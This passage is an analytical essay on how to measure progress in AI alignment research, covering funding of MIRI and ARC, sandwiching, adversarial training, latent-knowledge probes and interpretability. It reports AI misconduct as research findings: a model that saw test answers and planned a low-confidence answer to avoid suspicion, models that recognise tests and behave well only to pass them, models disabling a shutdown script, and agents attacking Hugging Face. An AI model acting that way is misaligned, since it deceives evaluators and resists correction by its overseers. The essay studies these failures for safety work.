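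Researchers should repeat the audit whenever the target changes. In 2022 ARC was developing heuristic arguments mainly for anomaly detection, but by 2026 it listed anomaly detection as optional and had put most of its effort into estimation. An auditor in 2022 would have given too little attention to the links that now matter most. Matolcsi's 2025 audit already needs revising because ARC has changed what it counts as an empirical regularity.

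Changes at AI companies can also break a link. ARC wants to watch a model's training from the beginning, but a company might keep adapting a base model it trained years earlier. Matolcsi understood ARC to believe that this could be fatal to the plan, and that ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch. Another commenter on *Returning to ARC* asked whether the agenda would still work for AI systems that keep learning after release. If companies deploy such systems widely, an explanation that was complete at release could soon be out of date, and ARC would have to add another link to its list.

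## Measuring progress without a system to test

An audit can show which links a plan depends on, but not whether the people working on one of them are making progress. A company that wants its coding model to cheat less can count how often it cheats before and after a change. MIRI's researchers had no comparable measure while they worked on logical induction, and neither did ARC's while they worked on ELK. A manager could count their theorems, posts, workshops and new colleagues, but all of these can increase without the group getting closer to a solution. Donations are no better as a guide. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records a surge in cryptocurrency donations in 2017. The surge was probably due to that year's steep rise in cryptocurrency prices, which had nothing to do with MIRI's mathematics.

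### Asking experts

When Open Philanthropy considered a grant to MIRI in 2016, it found MIRI's work especially difficult to evaluate, so it set up a fairly extensive review of five papers and results from 2015 and 2016 that MIRI considered its best. All five came from "agent foundations", the mathematical research on idealised reasoners that had been MIRI's main work until then.

Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether the mathematics was good and whether it would reduce the risks from AI more than other research would. It had trouble judging the quality. According to an abstract of the review, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its technical advisors saw limited potential in the agenda compared with other research directions. They agreed that it was unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about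 as much as the industrial revolution did.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for a year anyway. The abstract gives three reasons: MIRI's research might improve, MIRI had described the value alignment problem early, and the grant would increase the supply of research. MIRI (2016) announced that the grant was its largest so far and had a strong chance of renewal.

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support (2017)* describes a much larger renewal of $3.75 million over three years. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) quotes the main reason, a very positive review of logical induction by one machine learning researcher. The researcher was interested in AI safety, and both the field in general and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors considered them outstanding. Open Philanthropy had never found anyone else with comparable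 credentials who was similarly excited about MIRI's technical work. In 2019 Open Philanthropy made another grant, which its Committee for Effective Altruism Support investigated.

| Award | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $500,000 |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1,250,000 |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1,326,250 |

The 2019 grant was in addition to the 2017 one. If Open Philanthropy spread the payments evenly, MIRI received about $2.6 million a year while the grants overlapped, five times the 2016 figure.

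Some readers thought one anonymous opinion was a poor basis for the 2017 grant. The forum comment *Could we re-open this discussion in view of MIRI's achievements* contrasts the extensive explanation of the 2016 grant with the extremely brief one for the 2017 grant, which was more than seven times as large. The commenter also noted that the logical induction paper still hadn't appeared in a peer-reviewed journal two years after they first saw it online.

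The reviewer's enthusiasm may also reflect selection. If each well-qualified researcher has a 10% chance of loving a given agenda, a funder who asks ten of them has a 65% chance of finding at least one who does. Open Philanthropy didn't say in that passage how many people it had asked, so an outsider can't tell how surprising the enthusiasm was. The reviewer mostly addressed the quality of the work. The advisors' other worry was relevance, and a brilliant paper on logical uncertainty could still be useless for deep learning. Open Philanthropy did say that it wouldn't generally make a comparable grant to any lab on such a basis.

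The advisors' condition now looks likely to hold, since deep learning has come very far in the first half of their 20-year period. Nobody has yet shown that logical induction makes a trained network safer. That fits the advisors' verdict but can't prove it, because the work's supporters expected the benefits to come late.

In *Is the logical induction result going to be published/presented at a conference?*, a sceptic notes that much of the praise for logical induction came from MIRI's own circle, including former staff, and that an earlier "blockbuster" result in decision theory had so far disappointed. The sceptic had bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds on Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI, with the money going to the winner's chosen charity. Such a bet forces people to commit to a prediction, but it can only settle what a funder will think of the research.

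Researchers can now get expert review without waiting for a funder to arrange it. The Alignment Journal pays its reviewers, adds a bonus for early reviews, accepts preprints in any format and publishes a summary of the reviews with each paper. Its reviewers can check that a theorem is correct and new, but it is much harder for them to judge whether the theorem will help anyone build a safe system. The field is also small enough that reviewers may share the author's assumptions. Christiano, for example, sits on the journal's advisory board.

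### Becoming less confused

In November 2018, Nate Soares announced a new direction for MIRI's research and described its aim as "deconfusion", which roughly meant enabling people to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. For example, before Georg Cantor, a careful mathematician could easily reach contradictions by asking whether there are more whole numbers than even numbers. Cantor defined when two infinite collections have the same size, so mathematicians could ask this without contradiction. Logical induction did something similar for the probability that a distant digit of π is a 7.

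Becoming less confused is a reasonable aim for early research, when nobody knows which theorem to prove. But progress is hard to measure because it relies on researchers' own reports, and someone who has adopted a neat but mistaken theory will also feel less confused. To tell the difference, other people have to use the new concepts and see whether they run into contradictions.

MIRI made that check nearly impossible for its newest work. In the same announcement, Soares said MIRI would keep most results private unless it explicitly decided to release them. He worried that some insights could help people build more capable AI, and he thought researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to consider the effects of publishing each idea. Both are respectable reasons, but funders had to judge the work mainly by their opinion of the people doing it. Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant came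 about three months after the announcement.

In December 2020, MIRI reported that the research it had started in 2017 had largely failed, in the sense that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as the main effort. In January 2024, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of technical research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It also ended its agent foundations team that year.

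Few research groups admit failure so plainly, but because MIRI had kept the details private, outsiders couldn't learn which ideas had failed or why. Publishing a failed approach can save the next researcher some time, and it lets critics check whether the group gave up too early.

### Is there enough feedback?

Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, thought the whole field had this difficulty. He and Christiano debated it in writing in December 2022, and the discussion appeared the following year.

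Alfour expected it to be hard to turn money and time into useful research. Concepts such as "intelligence" and "alignment" are too big to study whole, and he argued that people are very bad at breaking them into manageable pieces without a lot of measurements to guide them. He also thought people are bad at building tests for abstract ideas and at agreeing about those ideas, and he was thinking of psychology, sociology and philosophy. As a result, funders can't tell good work from bad, so extra money may change very little.

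Christiano denied that feedback is so scarce. He argued that researchers could produce reward hacking in a laboratory and measure whether a remedy worked. He gave better than even odds that they could study deceptive alignment the same way if it turned out to be a real problem. Most proposed methods also depend on something researchers can check early. If a method requires understanding a model's internals, for instance, they can test whether they understand those of a model that isn't dangerous yet. He suggested looking for methods with no particular reason to break just when failure becomes catastrophic.

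Alfour doubted that laboratory results would carry over to deployed models. A deployed model might take notes on the internet, storing some of its knowledge outside its weights, where many interpretability tools would miss it. Christiano asked whether models would acquire the ability to keep such notes only around the time they became dangerous. Alfour replied that the ability itself would make them dangerous.

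Later events give each of them some support. A tool that examined only the weights of the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have missed the messages they sent one another. But people learned about reward hacking from the incident long before any AI could take over.

Christiano and Alfour also disagreed about budgets. Christiano expected alignment to receive 5–50% of total investment, depending on how severe the risks looked, while Alfour expected 1–5%. Christiano suspected that they really disagreed about what helps, and that Alfour would say much of the spending wasn't real alignment work. Open Philanthropy faced the same problem with MIRI. Evaluators can't measure progress without some view of which research matters, and people who disagree about that will interpret the same results differently.

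Adam Shimi had approached the question more abstractly in 2021, when he asked how a field can solve problems that haven't appeared yet. Scientists usually compare their theories with something they can observe, and engineers build something and test it. A researcher who worries about superhuman AI has nothing to observe or build yet, and can't safely wait for the first failure. Shimi looked for alternatives mainly in theoretical computer science, where people prove things about every possible program, including programs that nobody has written. He wanted alignment researchers to say how their work is supposed to produce knowledge, so that others could criticise it by standards that suit it.

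Worst-case research could make progress without a dangerous system to test. Similarly, Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and he didn't have to test programs one by one. But his proof required an exact definition of a program, and alignment researchers are still looking for equally exact definitions.

### Definitions, refutations and baselines

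When outsiders start using a definition, it is at least clear enough to use without asking its inventors. This has happened with ARC's computational no-coincidence conjecture. The 2025 *Shallow review of technical AI safety* lists, under "Heuristic explanations", a paper by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson that studies the conjecture using wide neural networks. Adoption is weaker evidence that a definition matters, because mathematicians also take up problems for fun. The logical induction criterion, for example, interested many people but gave developers nothing to use.

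Another possible measure is what a group has learned from refuted proposals, such as ARC's long list of ideas for ELK with a counterexample to each. Counting the refutations would be a mistake, because bad ideas are easy to refute. A refutation is worth more when it rules out a whole family of methods or shows what the next proposal must handle, as the better human simulator did for proposals that relied on better labels. A manager could check whether new proposals survive the old counterexamples. If they keep failing for the same reason, the group probably isn't making progress.

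An outside baseline gives a clearer signal of progress, and the history of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is good evidence for using one. ARC says it made cumulant propagation accurate only because it had set out to beat random sampling. For three years before that, nothing had forced anyone to find out how inaccurate the method was. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC researcher Eric Neyman wrote that 2025 had brought the fastest conceptual and theoretical progress he had seen since he first interned there in 2022. He thought the goal of beating sampling was more concrete than ARC's previous goals and more directly tied to applications.

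Michael Winer, describing the plan in a 2026 account for the Alignment Research Center, wrote that the new principle produced concrete technical problems, and that progress on those gave the researchers a clearer view of the big picture, which led to more technical progress. Neyman and Winer were judging a goal that their own organisation had chosen. That is a reason to discount their enthusiasm somewhat, but the error measurements don't depend on it.

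A baseline also lets people compete without accepting the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) view of alignment. ARC offered at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds of its estimation contest, and entrants needed only an algorithm with a low error. The results could embarrass ARC, since some of the best published entries relied on running the networks. Reviewers chosen for their interest in ARC's agenda might have taken much longer to point out that weakness.

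A clear standard also helps when strangers claim a breakthrough. In a comment on *Returning to ARC*, someone offered ARC a tool that had supposedly explained the 432-parameter AlgZoo model its researchers are stuck on. According to a summary that an AI model wrote for the commenter, the tool had calculated the AlgZoo model's accuracy from its weights as 0.953019, and random sampling had given the same figure.

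The agreement is suspiciously good. Reducing sampling's own typical error to one in a million would take about 45 billion samples here. If the commenter used far fewer, the most likely explanation is that the tool analysed the same inputs that the sampling used, in which case the two figures had to agree. The code was private, although the commenter offered to share it with ARC. None of this proves the claim wrong. The measurement to ask for is how much computation the tool needs compared with sampling, which is the comparison ARC cares about and is missing from the summary.

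The baseline's one serious limitation is that it measures only a single link in the plan. An estimator could beat sampling on every network in the contest and still be useless for aligning a language model. Researchers also tend to improve whatever they measure, so ARC could spend years on random networks because the score keeps getting better. Matolcsi thought that if ARC's big plan fails, people should compare its results with those of ordinary interpretability researchers, and shouldn't think less of ARC for having had an ambitious plan.

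### Small teams and unwritten plans

*Heuristic explanations* estimates that the equivalent of 1–10 full-time people work on ARC's agenda, which it classes as aimed at the worst case. In a group of that size, a couple of people may hold most of the plan in their heads.

Matolcsi found this out when he worked at ARC. Many of ARC's key questions had not been written down, so soon after joining he volunteered to describe its plans for the public. He kept putting it off because he couldn't present the plans in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, who had the fullest picture. He didn't manage it in more than a year, and wrote his posts only after he left. He apologised for the delay and blamed himself for much of ARC's public silence. He also noticed that discussions of the hardest questions often ended with somebody saying that ARC would deal with them after it had solved empirical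 regularities.

Christiano and Xu may have understood something that is hard to teach, as experts often do, or the plan may have been too vague for anyone, including them, to state correctly. A manager can't easily tell which, since we would expect confident seniors and a puzzled junior in both cases. ARC supported Matolcsi's critical posts, which counts in its favour, but people who doubt a plan they can't restate have a hard time getting others to take their doubts seriously.

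His experience suggests an easy test of deconfusion. A manager could ask a researcher who joined six months ago to write down the plan, then ask the senior people to mark the mistakes. If the senior people keep disagreeing about what the mistakes are, the plan isn't clear yet. ARC would probably do better on this test now. Winer listed the parts of the plan and said which were weak, though he made clear he was speaking only for himself.

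Much of the criticism of this research appears on forums instead of in journals. Forum review is fast, but nobody has to answer a comment, and nobody checks that the right people have read the post. Christiano answered detailed objections in the comments on *Returning to ARC*, but he wrote a long update beneath Matolcsi's post more than a year after it appeared, and by then Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond constructively. A funder who wants to know whether an objection still stands may have to read hundreds of comments.

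### Deciding when to stop

A group can use all these measures and still carry on for too long, because there is nearly always something left to try. MIRI took about three years to give up its 2017 research, and it hadn't said publicly beforehand what would count as failure. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues, explains that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team also changed course, moving from ambitious reverse engineering to solving problems directly and measuring progress with empirical feedback. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* thinks the field was wrong to largely abandon the ambitious version. The two sides can't easily settle whether the method failed or people lost patience, because they didn't agree on a standard in advance.

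In summer 2026 Christiano said that if ARC fails, there is a significant probability it will find out within 6–12 months, because it has a specific and falsifiable technical bet, unlike in earlier years. In his update to Matolcsi he called ARC's new answers bolder and less ambiguous, and thought this was good news for "either succeeding or failing faster".

Failing faster is valuable because it frees good researchers for other work. But a year without bad news would be only mildly encouraging. Suppose ARC starts with a 10% chance of success and never gives up by mistake. If it is going to fail, it has a 50% chance of finding that out within the year. After a year without discovering a failure, its chance of success rises to about 18%. If the chance of finding out were only 25%, its chance of success would rise to about 13%. Christiano didn't say how large a "significant" probability is, so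 these numbers are only illustrations.

He also didn't say how ARC would find out. The closest he came to a rule was telling a commenter that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training does. But under that rule ARC could keep moving from one failed method to another indefinitely. A rule for the whole agenda would need to specify a result, a date and who decides. For example, ARC could say that it will reconsider the agenda if it can't match sampling on the 432-parameter AlgZoo model by summer 2027. That is a demanding target, so ARC might reasonably choose a smaller model or a later date, provided it chose before seeing the results.

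By mid-November 2026 there was no sign of a verdict. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had not posted on its blog since June, and the blog had no final result from the AIcrowd contest, although entries had closed a month earlier. Later in November, Christiano and Wiblin still described leading ARC as Christiano's main role. Even the shorter of his two periods runs into early 2027, so the lack of a verdict isn't evidence of failure.

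Christiano doubts that there will be much time for slow research to produce results. He told BetaKit and other media that, unless politics slows AI down, he was sceptical that he would be doing any relevant research in five to ten years. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports a shorter estimate, of about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. On those odds, ARC could run out of time before it learned whether its bet had failed, and a funder who waited for the result might decide too late whether to support it.

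## Weighing theory against experiments on current models

Even if Christiano is right that ARC will discover a failure fairly quickly, doing so may take a year. A researcher who experiments on an existing model can often learn within weeks whether an idea works, and may notice something that nobody had thought to look for. But the results may not hold for much more capable systems.

### The case for practising on real models

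In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, argued for experiments on current models. Her main example was GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. It had absorbed enough information about illness that it could probably have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but when people asked for advice, it tended to imitate a random internet user. Researchers had to find a way to make it use that information, and to tell whether its advice was the best it could give, even if it had more medical information than they did. Cotra saw this as a small version of the problem of supervising an AI more capable than any person.

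She proposed "sandwiching" experiments, in which the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. For example, researchers could first train a model to translate between English and French using feedback from people fluent in both languages, to see how well it can do. They would then try to reach the same quality with feedback from people who barely know one of the languages. These people could split up the work or ask AI assistants for help, but they couldn't ask the bilingual speakers, who would only judge the result. Critics had used a similar translation problem as an objection to Christiano's amplification scheme, and sandwiching gives researchers a way to test that objection.

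Cotra expected us to get better at aligning capable models by practising on the most capable ones we have. If serious problems appear early, researchers can study them while models are still too weak to cause a catastrophe. She gave the example of an OpenAI project, led by Christiano, that used human ratings to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. The model's summaries were better than the ones the posters had written. But when the team optimised too hard for predicted ratings, the summaries became repetitive and offensive, so the team added a penalty for straying too far from human examples. A theorist could have foreseen that strong optimisation would exploit mistakes in the predicted ratings, but probably not how much optimisation it would take.

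She also argued against relying on worst-case research. There may be no single method that works under the worst assumptions about how networks learn, but one may still work for the networks we actually get. Experiments could find such a method, while a worst-case researcher would reject it. Experimental projects are also easier for funders to judge and for newcomers to join. Cotra guessed that a good software engineer could retrain in 6–12 months and start contributing.

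Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside made a broader case for experiments in their 2022 essay series *Pragmatic AI Safety*. They doubted that anyone could work out in advance what matters most in a system as complicated as a deep network, because people often discover this by tinkering. They wanted many partial safeguards instead of one airtight solution. They also wanted safety researchers to avoid speeding up AI in general, so they thought a project should improve safety by more than any gain in the model's capabilities would lead us to expect.

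### What practice may leave out

Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, both then at MIRI, commented on a draft of Cotra's essay. Yudkowsky was more positive than she had expected. He thought GPT-3's unused medical knowledge pointed to the bigger problem that nobody knew what the model was thinking. He therefore had more hope for research that looked for the knowledge inside the network than for research that only applied feedback from outside.

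He also warned that a sandwiching method might work only because of conditions that wouldn't last. The model might be too weak to understand its overseers' psychology, for example, or it might have searched only briefly for answers that would please them. He wanted researchers to list such conditions when they published a success. This is good advice for any experiment on a current model, because later researchers would then know what to check before relying on the result.

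Hubinger worried that people who tried to build a useful medical adviser would spend most of their time on medicine and product engineering. He preferred to ask them to make GPT-3 answer honestly. Cotra replied that people working on "honesty" might only correct errors that humans can already spot, but she wanted them to work on cases where the model knows more than they do. Hubinger thought this was a good point, though he still suspected there was a better way to frame the work.

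John Wentworth raised a more basic objection, that a project judged only by human approval will select for results that look good to humans. Sandwiching partly answers him because the bilingual speakers can catch a translation that merely looks good. But no group of people can check a model that knows more than everyone in this way, so developers would then have to assume that the method still works.

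Cotra conceded that her projects weren't designed to handle a model that behaves well until it can safely betray its developers. She expected to see smaller betrayals first, and hoped that studying them would show theorists what they needed to solve. She has since argued that naive training on human feedback would probably end in an AI takeover, but said in the discussion that followed that she was still fairly optimistic about sandwiching.

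### An attempt to eliminate failures

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Daniel Ziegler and colleagues, 2022) describes how Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, pursued a worst-case goal with a trained model. A language model continued short pieces of fiction, and a second model, the classifier, was meant to reject any continuation in which somebody got hurt. Injuries stood in for catastrophes, and the team hoped to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, let no injuries through.

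They used adversarial training. Contractors tried to write passages in which someone was injured but which the classifier accepted. The team added these passages to the training data, retrained the classifier and asked the contractors to try again. Some contractors had a software tool that helped them find which words to change. The contractors' average time to find a failure roughly doubled:

| | Before adversarial training | After |
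|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The team also found that it could make the classifier very strict without making the stories noticeably worse. On ordinary passages, the strict classifier let through only a few injuries per 100,000 continuations, but adversarial training hadn't lowered that rate.

Doubling the search time is a real improvement, but it is far from the worst-case standard and would barely hinder an adversary that needs only one failure. A hundred people using the tool for eight hours would find about 3,700 failures before the training and about 1,800 after it.

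Redwood said in a follow-up post that its first announcement of the project had been too positive for such weak results. It said that it had fallen well short of its aim and that failures, some of them blatant, still turned up in random samples. The correction is to Redwood's credit. It was possible because the project had a clear standard, so anybody could see that a contractor had found an injury in under half an hour.

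The study shows how far a method can be from worst-case reliability even when its average failure rate looks excellent. It was one team's attempt with 2022 models, so it doesn't show that adversarial training can't work. The task was easier than the one that worries Christiano in an important way, because anyone who reads the story can recognise an injury.

### Getting models to reveal what they know

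Researchers also looked for versions of ELK that they could test in experiments. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer questions correctly, but to make systematic errors when the prompt contained the name "Bob". The researchers then trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. They trained it on prompts where the model answered truthfully and tested it on prompts that mentioned Bob.

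They measured how well a score separates true statements from false ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap between the truthful and untruthful cases. For example, if the model's own answers scored 0.9 without Bob and 0.3 with him, the probe would score about 0.83 with him. The probe recovered 75% of the gap on questions harder than those it was trained on.

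This was good news because the networks could easily have stored the truth in a form that no simple probe could read, or discarded it when Bob's name appeared. But the experiment didn't test the hard case in ELK, because the researchers knew all the right answers and nothing pushed the models to hide them.

Later experiments used models with hidden goals or secrets. In one that Nanda, Smith and colleagues describe, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, and other researchers, who hadn't been told the goal, tried to discover it. Some teams succeeded, but they had access to a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so part of the task was closer to a clever text search than to working out the goal from the model itself. In tests of extracting secrets from models, one of the best methods was to write the first words of the model's answer,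 such as "My secret plan is", and let it continue.

A newer technique is much closer to the reporter that ARC imagined. *The Story So Far* (2026), an overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls it an "activation verbaliser". Researchers train one AI to read another's internal activity and describe it in English. They reward it for correctly describing things they can check, such as the text the other AI is reading or the hidden instructions it has received.

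After Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's 2026 models, came across the answers to a test, Anthropic used a verbaliser to describe the model's internal activity in words. According to the description, the model planned to give the right answer with low confidence because high confidence would look suspicious. The description is impressive because it matched what the model went on to do.

But researchers can train a verbaliser only on things they can check, a weakness ARC identified in 2021. *The Story So Far* notes that verbalisers guess when they lack the information. If developers use a copy of the suspect model as the verbaliser, they also rely on the honesty of a model they don't trust. If they train the suspect model to stop producing alarming descriptions, it may learn to think in ways the verbaliser can't interpret. These experiments have made extracting knowledge much more practical,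 but none tested the case in the last row of ARC's vault example, where no human could detect the theft.

### The pragmatic view of interpretability

Interpretability researchers had a similar dispute over theory and experiment at the end of 2025, when Nanda, Smith and colleagues explained why Google DeepMind's team had given up ambitious reverse engineering of neural networks. Nanda had already told 80,000 Hours that he had come to favor probes, which he called simple and boring but effective.

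The team's main evidence was its work on sparse autoencoders in 2024. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, in the hope that each number stands for one concept. The team measured progress by how accurately it could reconstruct the original activity from the list. The reconstruction error fell, but nobody could say how low it had to be for the lists to be useful.

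The team learned more by trying the lists on particular tasks. It had predicted that probes built from them would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The lists were good for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as whether a model recognises the person it is being asked about, but the team decided that this didn't justify so much of the field's effort.

The team now recommends choosing a "proxy task" that can be measured on today's models and should indicate progress towards a larger goal. A proxy task is good if success on it would change your mind about that larger goal. The team advises researchers to try the simplest methods first. Researchers can also explore out of curiosity, but the team suggests stopping after about two weeks to look for a task that would confirm what they think they have found.

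Its best example came from Anthropic, where the rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests dropped to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team compared the model's internal activity on two prompts to find a direction that represented awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The simple subtraction worked at least as well as methods based on sparse autoencoders, which researchers had spent years improving.

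This example shows both why experiments are useful and why they can mislead. Until 2025, the worry that models would recognise tests and behave differently was mostly theoretical. Without looking inside the model, Anthropic could have taken the 0% for a success. But 8% may not be the true rate either. The subtraction may have left some of the awareness in place, or made the model behave worse by changing something else. The DeepMind team doubts that it had this side effect here but says that researchers have to check for it.

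The team also described a case in which the simplest method was enough. In a test, some models disabled a script that would have shut them down. The team read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote before acting and found that the model was confused, because it had been told both to finish its mathematics problems and to allow the shutdown. Gemini always complied when given a prompt that clearly put shutdown first. Some of OpenAI's coding models later resisted even with the clearer prompt, so confusion about the instructions doesn't explain every model's behavior.

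### The ambitious reply

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the older goal of fully understanding how networks work in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which he wrote in a personal capacity. He compares experiments on behaviour to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which lets the programmer see many mistaken assumptions at once. He also argues that understanding is more likely to carry over to future systems, because people who know why a method works have a better idea of what would break it.

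Gao rejects the claim that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can test whether a "circuit", a small part of a network, explains a behaviour by disabling the rest of the network and checking whether the behaviour persists. In 2022 researchers found a circuit for a simple language task that included more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, or over 1,500 channels. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

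That is a large reduction, but they got it partly by training new models designed to be easier to interpret. Gao guesses that they can extend the technique to existing models. His next big goal is a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a 2018 model. He also admits that every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can think of, so they use weaker ones. He counts progress as doing well on gradually stricter tests.

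The two sides therefore disagree about what their measurements are for. Nanda, Smith and colleagues want even ambitious projects to show that they help with a useful task. Gao is satisfied for now if an explanation of a small model is simpler and more faithful than the last one. ARC uses a third standard, matching random sampling. A circuit could pass Gao's test, and even help somebody fix a model, without letting ARC calculate how often the model is right.

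A commenter on Gao's essay doubted that full understanding was possible, because a human can't hold all the details of a large network in mind. Even answering one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer. The commenter saw little reason to call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic if researchers settle for answers that are merely more reliable. ARC doesn't need a human to hold all the details in mind, because an algorithm would use the explanation, but ARC still has to find one.

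Another commenter argued that pragmatic methods are limited. If developers keep changing a model until a probe stops detecting a problem, the model may still have the problem in a form the probe misses. Someone who understood the cause could fix that instead. This is a good reason to want full understanding, but it would still be just as hard to achieve.

Richard Ngo, replying to the DeepMind team, objected to choosing research by its expected impact within ten years, arguing that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said how their theories would change the world before they had them. Rohin Shah answered that the great majority of progress comes from smaller steps, and that many people think such steps can greatly reduce the risk from AI. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but it thinks too many already do. Whether too many do is hard to check, since people disagree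 about which projects count as ambitious, and the team admits that it can't easily tell how crowded the area is.

### What happened to these tools in 2026

Anthropic's work on Mythos supports the pragmatic view that partly understood tools can be useful. According to *The Story So Far*, a probe indicated that, 8–17% of the time, the model knew it was being tested. Suppressing that awareness modestly increased some kinds of bad behaviour, such as cooperation with harmful instructions, but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Nobody knew how much of the awareness the intervention had removed. Anthropic also made its tests less obvious, which doesn't depend on interpreting the model correctly.

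Another intervention backfired. Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to find internal features that were active when Mythos took risky actions, including one for security risks. Suppressing some of these features made the model more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to recognise that an action was dangerous and should be avoided. Experimenters hope to find surprises like this early, and this one would be hard to predict from a general theory of misalignment. It also shows the risk of changing a part of a network that people only partly understand.

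Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which finds the internal directions that most increase a model's tendency to say a particular word. These directions seem to capture concepts that the model can report and use in multi-step reasoning. When a model is asked for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, "France" becomes active, though it is in neither the question nor the answer. If researchers replace it with "China", the model answers "yuan". But these directions typically account for only 6–7% of the variation in how the model represents a concept, so a monitor that reads only them could miss a lot.

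Relying on simple methods also has a drawback. The DeepMind team often starts by reading a model's written reasoning, but critics said that some design choices in GPT-6 had weakened this source of evidence. *The Story So Far* reports that when people suggested interpretability as a substitute, experts replied that it wasn't good enough yet. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* partly blames the demand for quick results. Interpretability takes extra work, so if it always has to beat simpler methods on the same task, the research that produces the most understanding may not survive.

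No result from 2026 has settled the argument. Pragmatic tools have helped developers inspect models that people use, and no complete mechanistic explanation has done that yet. But none of these tools would let a developer rule out a hidden plan, which ambitious researchers want to be able to do.

### How Christiano would divide the work

Christiano wants most alignment work to go into scientific understanding, which is partly a change of mind. In *Returning to ARC*, he says his 2016 essay on "prosaic" alignment focused too much on new methods and that he underrated scientific understanding at the time. He now recommends only "a bit of effort" on fundamentally new methods, but doesn't give percentages.

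Most researchers who try to improve how models generalise train them to do well on the available data, then adjust the architecture or the order of the training material so that they also behave well elsewhere. ARC wants to define a loss that directly measures behaviour in situations developers can't reproduce in a laboratory. This distinction isn't the same as the one between experiments and theory. Christiano told a commenter that both approaches could be called work on generalisation, but that ARC is willing to make much larger changes to get the generalisation it wants.

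The usual approach is a bet that developers can change how a model generalises by adjusting details of its training, without making it much less capable. Researchers can test this by training, say, ten versions of a model with different training details. If some versions cheat on 2% of tasks and others on 40%, the details matter, and scientists can try to find out why. If all ten cheat at about the same rate, and more effort doesn't change this as the models improve, a fundamentally new method looks more necessary. Such experiments can help researchers decide how much effort to put into a backup plan. However, they would have to deal with models that recognise tests, because all ten versions might avoid cheating while being tested and score 0%.

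It is less clear that experiments would provide the new method. Christiano doubts they would, because he thinks the most dangerous failures may look much like those we have already seen. Redwood's study is consistent with his doubt, since it measured clearly how far adversarial training fell short but didn't show how to remove the remaining failures.

Experiments on Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos are a partial counterexample to Christiano's argument. Researchers found an unexpected problem and learned something about how to respond. But they used existing techniques, and they were repairing a measurement rather than removing a model's reason to deceive. Christiano's argument seems stronger for failures that people have predicted in detail than for those that surprise them.

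The right share of effort for theory depends partly on how much each extra person can add, so his estimate of a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down can be consistent with giving theory only "a bit" of the effort. In a 2021 discussion with Hubinger, Cotra said that Christiano's research had limited room for more people and that few could do it well. If that is still true, hiring a hundred theorists might add very little. The share should grow if theorists produce problems that others can work on, as ARC tried to do with its estimation contest.

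### Choosing between them and knowing when to switch

Experiments on current models are the better choice when those models already show the failure or researchers can safely create it, provided people can tell whether a remedy has worked. They are especially good for finding mistakes in how developers use existing methods. Someone who expects dangerous systems within a few years and thinks they will resemble today's also has good reason to prefer experiments, because the results may arrive in time to be used.

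Theory is more useful when no available test could distinguish a good result from a well-hidden failure, or when researchers can't say what a successful experiment would show. It also makes sense for problems that would be unsafe to encounter for the first time in a deployed system. A theorist who relies on this argument should be able to explain why a smaller version of the problem wouldn't be informative.

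A theoretical project should move towards experiments once somebody can state its claim precisely enough to test. ARC reached that point when it began comparing its estimates with random sampling. A project should also move if a failure that researchers had to imagine appears in a real model, as happened with models that recognise when they are being tested. Cotra told Hubinger that people who think they have a special insight should pursue it for at least a couple of years, and go back to aligning existing models if it isn't going well.

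The signs that an experimental project needs more theory are harder to notice, because its numbers may still be improving:

- Nobody can say what score would be good enough, which was the trouble with reconstruction error in sparse autoencoders.
- The remedy helps against attacks used in training but leaves other failures as common as before. Redwood saw this with random samples.
- A perfect score has two explanations that the test can't separate, such as a model that is aligned and one that knows it is being tested.
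- Each new remedy works for a while and then fails for the same reason as the last.

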